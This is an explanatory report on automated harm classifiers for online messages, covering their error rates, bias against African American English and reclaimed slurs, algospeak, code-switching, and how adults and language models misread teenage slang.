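# Detecting harm in changing youth slang, algospeak and mixed-language text

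## Harm classifiers, their errors, and the ways young people's language changes

A harm classifier is a program that decides whether a text is harmful. Social networks, game companies, schools and chatbot makers use these programs to check far more messages than their staff could read for bullying, hate speech, signs of self-harm, and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Classifiers range in complexity from a list of forbidden words to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which is given the platform's rules followed by the message.

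Most of these systems learn from texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The labellers were usually adults who did the work some time ago, and young people may since have adopted other words, respelled old ones or started switching languages mid-sentence. A classifier can then flag harmless messages or miss harmful ones, and reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

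### How a classifier reaches a decision

Building a harm classifier starts with collecting texts, typically posts or chat messages, which annotators then label following written guidelines. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 240,000 tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, and used the majority label. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are neutral, and neutral tweets are easier to label.

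A program then trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as often as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the model is never given the guidelines. It learns to identify harm by whatever features the harmful examples share and the harmless ones lack, whether or not the guidelines mention them.

The trained model gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful, and decide what to do with the texts above it. Discord, a chat service on which communities run their own servers, lets moderators block a flagged message, send themselves an alert or temporarily stop the sender from posting. It recommends alerts for words that also have innocent uses, so that a person can check the context.

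Classifiers often lack the context they need to recognise harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a step in grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless when an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. A system that scores one message at a time must give both messages the same score, and more training on single messages will not change that.

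### Four kinds of classifier

A word list needs no training. The software looks for words that someone has typed in, with no score or threshold. Discord's AutoMod matches whole words or phrases exactly, ignoring capitals. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, offers community owners a similar tool, in which a ban on "fruit" does not catch "fruits" or "fruity". Moderators can loosen the match, but Discord warns that a ban on anything containing "cat" also catches "scathing" and "locate".

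A toxicity classifier is a model, usually fairly small and fast, trained on labelled examples to identify "toxicity", a loose term for rude, abusive or threatening language. One current example is an openly available model from the TextDetox project, with fourteen listed training languages.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and a great deal of research relies on it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the classifier, and criticises it with good reason. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real conversation, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such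 comments are harmful. Researchers chose their own thresholds, often without reporting them. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model, including new slurs and coded language, but did so with little or no notice. When researchers rescored one standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Nobody will be able to repeat such measurements after the service closes.

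A guard model is a language model further trained to judge whether messages to or from a chatbot are safe. Platforms can also use one on ordinary posts. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the paper on one recent guard model, Llama Guard set the pattern, in which the developer gives the model a list of risk categories and instructs it to classify text against them. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a newer design in which the operator writes a question about the text in ordinary language, such as whether it encourages self-harm. The score is based on the probability the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no". As with other classifiers, a threshold then determines which texts are flagged.

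A platform can also skip the special training and give its written policy to a general language model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the social network Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words. Google's Gemini 3.5 did best. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the bare category descriptions roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts and brought them closer to human judgements. On random posts, Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it is built on, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

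A written policy defines what counts as harm, and a developer can revise it in an afternoon when the rules change. But it doesn't give the model the meaning of a word that teenagers coined last month.

In practice, the types overlap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that applies whatever policy the developer supplies. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for young users. They cover six topics, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but none has bullying or grooming in its name. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content.

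Large platforms therefore run their classifiers in stages. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter in which fixed rules and small specialised models handle most of the chat, and very large models check only the messages that the small ones classify with low confidence. Roblox credits the combination with a twentyfold cut in missed attempts to share or request personal information, but gives no matching figure for false alarms. It also admits that small models are poor at finding terms that are still evolving. This may be a problem for the design, because a small model that has learned the wrong meaning of a word may misclassify a message with high confidence, and the message then never reaches the large model.

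### Counting the mistakes

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Where harm is rare, far more than 5% of the flags from a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate are wrong.

Take 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate. It catches 800 harmful messages. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 4,950. So 800 of its 5,750 flags are right, or 14%. In general, if p is the share of texts that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate,

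precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

On a test set in which half the messages were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%. For half of its flags on the real messages to be correct, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% at the same miss rate.

Now suppose that new slang raises the miss rate to 60%. The classifier then catches 400 harmful messages, and precision falls to about 7.5%. The number of missed harmful messages triples, from 200 to 600, but the total number of flags drops by only 7%, from 5,750 to 5,350, so a moderator reviewing the flags would see little sign of the change. This example also leaves out the false alarms that slang causes. If the false-positive rate doubled at the same time, precision would fall below 4%.

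Harm is about this rare in general traffic. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts harmful, and Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.7% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hate speech. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful ones with a precision of 0.55, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% of which were harmful, both models had a precision of at least 0.87. Gemini's figures on the random posts imply a false-positive rate of only about 1.5%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong because so few posts were harmful. Bluesky's own system made no false flags on the random posts, but it caught only 12% of the harmful ones. The random sample contained only 27 harmful posts, so these results are imprecise.

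Tonneau and colleagues found a larger gap in models available in August 2024, which are now old. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was 87.2% on sentences written for testing and 9.4% on random tweets. The drop was partly due to the rarity of hateful tweets, but the models also gave many of their highest scores to tweets that were offensive without being hateful.

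All of these rates, apart from average precision, depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier miss less harm but flag more harmless talk. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Google's *Classification*, a lesson for developers, explains it as the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare harm is, so it can be high even when precision is low. The classifier with the 14% precision has an AUC of about 0.96 if the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width.

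Sabadin and colleagues report both error rates alongside the AUC. They used English test sentences written to be difficult. Some express hate without slurs or swearing, and others are harmless but resemble hate, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier (TextDetox) | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
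| Guard model (Qwen3Guard, 8B) | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Guard model (PolyGuard) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

A word list gives no score, so its last figure is the average of its success rates on the two groups, where 0.5 is again guessing. Native speakers reached 0.99 on that measure. The two guard models rank the sentences about equally well, yet PolyGuard flags more than twice as many harmless ones, so much of the difference between them probably comes from where the cut-off is set. The sentences are meant to trick classifiers, so the false-positive rate is unlikely to reach 61% in ordinary chat. Developers also built both guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. All three authors have ties to a company that sells a rival approach, but they used public test sentences and open models, which others can check.

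### Slang, algospeak, code-switching and dialect

A classifier can misclassify a teenager's message for quite different reasons. People tend to call them all "slang", but it is useful to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

Slang is informal vocabulary that marks membership of a group, here mostly adolescents. "I'm dead", written under a friend's joke, means the joke was funny. Some slang is newly coined and some, like "dead" here, gives an old word a new meaning; linguists call both neologisms. Errors begin at labelling, when an annotator from outside the group takes the phrase literally or misses an insult. Slang also changes quickly, so labels that were once correct go out of date.

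Algospeak is the altered or substitute wording that writers use because they expect automated moderation to penalise the usual words. For example, "unalive" spread because people expected filters to punish "kill", and a pupil may now write in homework that "Romeo unalives himself in act five". Algospeak can cause errors when a classifier scores text, because the new wording does not match the word list or the training examples, even if these are all labelled correctly. Writers use it in response to the last stage of the process, when posts are blocked or penalised.

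Spelling alone does not show whether a word is algospeak. Roblox gives the example of a player who types "There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" to warn a friend, who sees only a row of hash marks. The player might have left out the vowels to get past the filter, or may just have been typing in a hurry.

Code-switching is the use of two languages in one conversation or sentence, as in "Mañana tenemos quiz, so study tonight." This example contains no slang or deliberate disguise. The problem arises in data collection, because developers mostly gather texts one language at a time. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, neither language's resources then cover mixed speech. Writing a language in another script causes a similar problem. Their word list had its Hindi entries in the Devanagari script, but the Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, so the list flagged none of them. Its false-positive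 rate was 0% and its miss rate was 100%.

A dialect is a stable variety of a language with its own grammar. In African American English, which many Black Americans speak, "She be studying after school" means that she regularly studies then, and this use of "be" follows a consistent grammatical rule. People mistake the dialect for slang partly because teenagers of every background borrow words from it, but it is neither new nor a way to evade filters. In research that Sabadin and colleagues review, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. This bias comes from the labels in the training data, so adding newer tweets will not fix it if annotators keep misjudging the dialect in the same way.

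## How annotators' judgements become bias against dialects

Bias against African American English starts when annotators judge whether tweets are rude out of context. They usually see only the text, without the author's name or the surrounding conversation. The dialect's ordinary wording can sound coarse to annotators who don't speak it. When it does, they mark harmless tweets as offensive, and a model trained to match their labels learns to treat the dialect's features as signs of harm.

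In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect consider neither toxic.

### From labels to false alarms

Twitter data rarely includes users' race, so Sap and colleagues used an existing program to estimate the dialect of each tweet. Its developers had matched the words in about 60 million tweets to census data for the places the tweets came from. Sap's team applied the program to two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled for other researchers. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with "abusive" at 0.35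 in one of about 100,000. Its correlation with hate speech was slightly negative in the first collection and weak (0.14) in the second, so annotators seem to have mistaken the dialect for rudeness more than for hatred.

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the kind typical of mostly white areas. The second classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for the dialect and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

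Overall accuracy hid the problem because the first classifier was right on 94.3% of the dialect tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. These figures can be correct only if annotators had labelled at least about 88% of the dialect tweets in the test data offensive. A model that labels nearly every dialect tweet offensive will then be right nearly all the time, judged by the annotators' labels.

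*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested for this bias in five collections, including the two that Sap's team used, by training a simple classifier on each. The researchers ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write in language associated with Black Americans, and 14.5 million by people who mostly write in language associated with white Americans. In nine of the classifiers' eleven negative categories, which included sexism, harassment and spam, they flagged significantly more of the Black-aligned tweets. The widest gaps came from the classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet collection, which labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones.

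Neither team checked whether the tweets in these large samples were harmless, and one group may swear more. Davidson and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with "bitch", one classifier labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the disparity, but probably not all of it.

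Bias also enters before annotation, when researchers collect tweets. They often search for terms from a list of hate words, some of which are common in African American English. The resulting collection contains a great deal of the dialect, mostly in tweets with swearing or slurs.

Even perfectly accurate labels can bias a model in this way. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people on those pages often used it as an insult. The classifier learned to associate the word with toxicity and gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

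### Who the annotators are and what they believe

If outsiders misread a dialect, annotators from the community that speaks it should label it differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in two US studies, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in ordinary annotation work.

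Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English. The researchers had expected a difference, and the result does not easily fit the simple explanation that outsiders misjudge the dialect. Race may be a poor proxy for knowing the dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak it and some other people do. The first study also had few Black participants (13%), and its dialect posts contained no swearing.

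Annotators' beliefs were more closely related to their ratings than their race was, but the relationship was weak for dialect posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In the second study, whose posts could include swearing and slurs, conservative annotators rated the dialect as both more offensive and more racist. The relationship was stronger for posts hostile to Black people, which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). The annotators who most objected to the dialect were therefore also somewhat more likely to overlook racism.

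Sap and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Perspective API. On dialect posts, its scores agreed better with annotators who believe there is one correct way to use English. On anti-Black posts, they agreed better with annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.17 for low scorers). The second difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot. If the pattern holds, one classifier can over-flag a group's speech while missing abuse aimed at that group.

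### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

Members of some communities use reclaimed slurs among themselves with affection or pride, though the same words are insults when an outsider says them. In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote thousands of short test sentences, each with a clear correct answer. Of these, 81 use reclaimed slurs harmlessly, as in "We fought hard for queer rights."

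Two models that the researchers trained on existing hate-speech data correctly classified 39.5% and 33.3% of the slurs used in solidarity. Perspective API got 28.4% right, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter, got 18.5%. All four were right at least 98% of the time on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. That seems plausible and fits what Dixon's team found with "gay", though nobody has tested it on these four systems.

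Mock insults can cause a similar error even without a slur. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in a study that Sabadin and colleagues summarise, ran a toxicity classifier on the tweets of prominent American drag queens and found that many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade elaborate insults as a friendly game, which also helps them cope with real hostility, and the classifier could not distinguish the game from an attack. A toxicity score mostly measures rudeness, and white nationalists can write politely, so the comparison with them is less damning than it sounds. It does show that ranking accounts by toxicity is a bad way to find dangerous ones.

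Non-binary people may face the same problem. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which tweets from less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. The researchers think the algorithms misclassify language common in queer communities as abuse.

### One threshold, unequal errors

A platform normally applies one threshold to everybody. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, with its bell-curve scores, has a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate on standard English, but scores every message in a dialect half a standard deviation (a measure of the curve's width) higher. The first row of the table shows the result. The second row shows what happens if the platform raises the threshold for everyone until the dialect's speakers also have a 5% false-positive rate.

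| Threshold | Harmless flagged, standard English | Harmless flagged, dialect | Harmful missed, standard English | Harmful missed, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 12.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Raised for everyone | 1.6% | 5% | 37% | 20% |

If all the messages in that example were in the dialect, the false alarms would rise from 4,950 to about 12,500. A moderator who checked the AUC for each group would miss this increase, because the shift doesn't change the ranking within each group. Dixon and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation of three groups. Each group had an AUC of 0.93, but the pooled AUC was only 0.79, because harmless messages in one group outscored harmful ones in the others.

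A shift of half a standard deviation is a modest assumption. If real scores followed such curves, the false-positive rates that Sap's team measured in 2019 would correspond to a shift of more than one standard deviation. Their results also give some support to the lower miss rate for the dialect. The classifier trained on the larger collection labelled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of the dialect tweets with those labels.

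### Whether the bias has shrunk

Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) is the most direct recent test of toxic-bert, an openly available toxicity classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a competition. Ghimire used it to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. The mean score for "identity hate" was almost nine times as high for the African American English tweets, although still below 0.05. The classifier also flagged more of these tweets at every threshold except the extremes.

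The benchmark has several weaknesses. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and took the dialect labels from the same program that Sap's team had used, so no person checked either the dialect or the harm. The median dialect tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for much of the difference in means, and some of those tweets may be abusive. The developers have also replaced the model with a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

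Ghimire's ratio of 1.8 is not evidence that the bias is fading, even though the 2019 ratios were two or more, because it compares average scores while the 2019 ratios compare how many tweets a classifier flagged. The 2025 test also used a classifier trained on old comments, so it mostly shows that a classifier with an old bias can still be downloaded.

Language models have brought other kinds of dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. These models were about 4% less accurate, on average, on texts in African American English and tended to score mainstream English higher. Haq and Saldías also cite an estimate that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because toxicity filters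 remove it. If so, the errors of older classifiers carry over into newer models, which are trained on too little of the dialect to learn how its speakers use it.

Haq and Saldías asked two fairly small language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete more than 2,000 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. When the request was in African American English, the models almost never refused, and their answers on sensitive topics were more negative. When the user wrote in standard English and mentioned being Black, the models refused more often. The dialect therefore made the models less cautious, the reverse of its effect on toxicity classifiers. However, the dialect request was a single fixed sentence, drafted with help from a language model, and the text to be completed stayed in standard English. The result may therefore reflect the request's exaggerated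 wording, such as "Yo", more than the way people really write. The experiment also measured refusals rather than moderation.

Comparable dialect tests of guard models are hard to find. The evaluation by Sabadin and colleagues covers eleven languages but does not separate the dialects of English. It is therefore unclear whether the bias has shrunk in the systems that platforms are now adopting. To find out, researchers would need to run old and new classifiers on the same set of everyday messages in both dialects, labelled by people who speak them.

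### Changing the labels

The simplest remedy is to give annotators context about a text's dialect or author. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of online workers judge the same 1,351 tweets, collecting five judgements per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race, and the third saw a prompt to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of judgements, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Only the prompt about race significantly reduced how often workers said these tweets offended them personally, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

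That is a large effect for an extra line of instructions, but three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. There was also no correct answer to compare theirs with, so the experiment shows that workers called fewer tweets offensive, not that they judged them better. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can sometimes strengthen annotators' hidden biases. In large datasets, a program also has to identify the dialect, and it makes mistakes.

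Recruiting annotators from the community is the more obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In the later study by Sap's team, Black and white annotators rated the dialect similarly. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five collections that Davidson's team tested, and its classifier still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often. Neither study selected annotators for speaking the dialect, so neither shows that speakers would make the same mistakes. Sap and colleagues recommend including speakers of African American English, or people who understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. A platform would also have to change how it combines the labels, because in a majority vote among three annotators, two who don't know the dialect can outvote one who does.

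### Changing the training

Other methods change what the model learns from the labels instead of how annotators assign them. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, containing the identity terms most over-represented in abuse. The differences in false-positive rate between terms fell by 29% in total, while the AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the harmless examples of those terms. The method needs a list of the affected words, which is easy to write for identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" but much harder for the grammar of a dialect.

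Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried adversarial training, which needs no word list. A second model is trained to predict a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it, while the classifier is trained to produce representations that make this prediction fail. They report a substantially lower false-positive rate for African American English with little loss in hate speech detection. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes another approach, which corrects the labels automatically. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets in white-aligned English, so that they could check a suspicious label against a version without the dialect's features.

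Annotators' bias in the test labels can also distort the evaluation of these methods, because a model can be marked wrong for correctly classifying a dialect tweet as harmless. A small drop in measured accuracy may therefore mean that the model has got worse or that it has become less biased, and researchers can only find out which with better labels.

### The cost of lowering sensitivity

A platform that skips all this and simply flags less, to spare a dialect's speakers, also protects those speakers less, according to Sabadin and colleagues. They argue this from first principles and offer no measurements for dialects, but the table above supports their argument. Raising the threshold for everyone increases the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses from 9% to 20% in dialect and from 20% to 37% in standard English. Much of the abuse that Black users receive is presumably in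 standard English, so the second increase would affect them too.

Flagging fewer posts may not spare the people who are wrongly flagged. In the *HateCheck* tests, SiftNinja caught no more than 10% of openly hateful statements that used neither slurs nor swearing, yet it flagged over 80% of the harmless reclaimed slurs. If a classifier reacts mainly to particular words, as this one does, raising its threshold would probably make it miss the few such hateful statements it still catches long before it stopped flagging harmless ones.

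A separate, higher threshold for the dialect would avoid some of these losses. In the example, it gives both groups the same error rates, but only because the classifier ranks messages equally well in both. The platform would also have to guess each user's dialect, which in effect sorts people by a proxy for race. An abuser could imitate the dialect to get the higher threshold. Better training data takes longer to produce, but it is the only one of these options that can reduce both errors at once.

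### How teenagers inherit the bias

Much English youth slang comes from African American English. "Bae" (a boyfriend or girlfriend), "lit" and "no cap" all spread from Black speakers to teenagers of every background. Sap and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 on the growing use of the dialect by non-Black social media users. These studies are evidence that the dialect is spreading, but they don't establish what share of teenage slang came from it.

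African American English and youth slang overlap in the research data. One of the posts that Sap's team chose to represent the dialect uses "thirsty" to mean overeager, which is now common youth slang. Ghimire includes a tweet that reads only "Smh", short for "shaking my head". The program gave it a 90% probability of being African American English, though a teenager in Leeds or Toronto could send the same message.

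A classifier that associates such words with toxicity will give higher scores to anyone who uses them. The effect is probably strongest for Black teenagers, because classmates who borrow the vocabulary mostly don't adopt the dialect's grammar. But none of these studies separated teenagers' posts from adults', so the size of the effect on teenagers is unknown. It may shrink for some words as they spread, because newer training data would contain more harmless examples of them, as it already does of swear words.

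Annotators' age could add to the problem. In the study of beliefs, people with more traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), and the researchers note that such judgements may differ between generations. Adults who label teenagers' messages are also outsiders, even if they grew up speaking the same dialect.

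## Teenage slang that adults and models misread

Adults may misjudge a teenager's message because they don't know what a phrase means, or because they understand every word but don't see why it would hurt. A glossary helps only with the first problem. Classifiers trained on adults' labels can reproduce both kinds of mistake.

### Knowing what a phrase means

*Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) is one of the few direct tests of whether adults and models understand young people's slang. Manisha Mehta led the study while she was at middle school in California. She and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions that Generation Alpha (people born between 2010 and 2024) use in games, on social media and in videos. They asked 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, four language models and 24 young people aged 11 to 14 to explain the expressions, describe how their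 meaning varies between platforms, and recognise when they could be harmful.

| Group | Meaning | Variation between platforms | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 32% |

GPT-4 and the professional moderators both scored much lower on harmful use than on meaning. GPT-4 scored 64% on meaning but only 38% on harmful use, so it could often identify what an expression usually meant without recognizing how someone could turn it against another person. The moderators dropped from 72% to 38%.

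The models did best with openly hostile phrases, recognising 66% to 76% of them. One example is "you're such a pick me", an insult for somebody who seeks approval by putting others down. They scored 38% to 49% on disguised insults such as "is it acoustic", a mocking way to call someone autistic, which the models treated as neutral. Scores were even lower, at 32% to 42%, for expressions that had become hostile over time.

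### "Let him cook" as praise and as mockery

"Let him cook" means roughly "leave him to it, he knows what he's doing". Mehta and Giunchiglia give two gaming conversations that contain it. In one, the players are admiring a streamer who is very good at building. One writes "Fr fr let him cook" ("fr" is short for "for real"), and another expects the streamer to win the tournament. In the other, a player scoffs at somebody who thinks he can beat him one against one, and his friend replies "Let him cook lmaoo". The player predicts an "L", meaning a loss, and the friend answers with a row of skull emojis, which stand for dying of laughter.

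The phrase has the same literal sense both times, but the second speaker doesn't mean it. A word list can't distinguish the two uses, and a classifier that scores one message at a time has only "lmaoo" as a clue, which also appears in friendly messages. The whole exchange gives much better evidence, since the first message expresses doubt about the opponent's ability and the later ones express eagerness to see him lose.

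Even then, the mockery may not be bullying, because friends who play together every evening say this sort of thing constantly. A moderator would want to know whether the target was in the chat, whether this happened every day, and whether he could answer back. The phrase doesn't show any of that, so even a model that explains perfectly what "let him cook" can mean can't decide what to do with a particular message.

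### How far to trust the scores

The young people's 92% score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers scored answers against interpretations that young users had validated. The focus groups about the expressions and the test each had 24 participants aged 11 to 14. If they were the same people, they were scored partly against interpretations they had helped validate.

The tests also differed. The young people saw screenshots and considered hypothetical conversations, whereas the models got only the phrase and a question, so the models' scores may be too low for a model that sees the conversation. The scores may also be too high for a model that has to notice the problem unprompted, because the models were told that the phrase came from Generation Alpha and asked to look for safety concerns, a hint that no moderation system gets.

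The results mostly leave out false alarms, so a model that read a harmful meaning into every expression could have scored well on harmful use. The paper reports 23% more false positives for expressions common among minority youth, which would fit the dialect bias in older classifiers, but it doesn't explain how the researchers measured this. It also gives no version numbers for GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. With only 100 expressions, a gap of a few points between two models means little.

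Nobody appears to have repeated the test with models released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which compared several models' definitions of queer slang with reference definitions. Every model did worst when it saw only the term. Telling it that the term was slang, or giving it an example sentence, improved the definition, but all the models still scored below people. This supports the suspicion that testing models on a bare phrase understates what they know, but it also suggests that they have real gaps in their knowledge.

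Newer models would probably do better on Mehta and Giunchiglia's list, if only because "skibidi" and "rizz" have since appeared in newspapers and dictionaries. A high score would show that the models had learned old slang. A fair repeat of the test would need new slang, whole conversations and harmless examples.

In *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, a student workshop paper, Ishita and Mamidi (2025) had four systems translate more than 100 slang terms from English into Hindi. "GOAT", short for "greatest of all time", came out as the animal, and "bet", which means "agreed", came out as a wager. The researchers attribute about 89% of the errors to missed cultural meaning and count 73% of gaming terms as mistranslated.

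In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, by contrast, people and models understood gaming terms best. Both results can be right, because a system may correctly interpret "GG" as "good game" and still fail to translate it into natural Hindi. But the workshop study is weak evidence. It gives no overall error rate for any of the four systems, and many of its terms, such as "L8R" and "noob", are older than the generation it studies. It also gives the average length of a Gen Alpha term as 2.9 characters in one place and 1.9 in another. Nobody in the study had to judge whether a message was harmful.

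### Messages that hurt only the young

*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies messages that adults find harmless and young people find toxic. The researchers recruited 66 people in China aged 13 to 21 and built an app, YouthLens, where participants entered and labelled hurtful messages they had received. Three of the researchers, all adults, discarded every message that they also found toxic, which left 1,794. Each participant then judged 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless in two public Chinese datasets. This added 3,298 messages, for a total of 5,092.

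If no two participants saw the same texts, they judged 19,800 between them and objected to about one in six. The paper elsewhere gives a total of only 3,588 toxic utterances without explaining the difference, so the true share may be lower. Age can't account for all of these objections, because any two adults would also disagree about some of the texts, and each text apparently got only one young person's opinion. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from youth, the researchers would have needed a second group of adults to judge the same texts. Only five participants were under 16, and 35 were 19 or older.

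The team then tested classifiers on these utterances mixed with texts that everyone had considered harmless. They first gave each language model only the text, then added the reader's age and gender, the sender's relationship to the reader, and general advice about what young people find toxic. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) four of the models on part of the collection. The table shows the share of texts each system classified correctly.

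| System | Text alone | With details | With details, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.440 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.677 | – |
| GLM-4 | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.540 | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.495 | 0.572 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.566 | 0.599 | 0.563 |

One older model flagged nearly everything and was right 57% of the time, so the participants must have considered about 57% of the test texts toxic. A classifier that flagged nothing would have been right about 43% of the time. Perspective API scored 44%, so it probably flagged almost nothing. That is unsurprising, since adults had judged every text in the test acceptable. A classifier that matched the adults' judgement perfectly would miss every harmful message in the test. GPT-4o, given the text alone, did only slightly better than a classifier that flagged everything.

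The best result, 0.732, came from GLM-4, a Chinese model. Details about the reader and sender contributed little to this, raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, while fine-tuning on young people's labels added almost nine. The researchers didn't fine-tune the model without those details, so the combination may also have helped. They also marked every text from the public datasets as coming from a stranger. The sender's identity therefore indicated how a text had been collected, and a fine-tuned model may have learned to use that.

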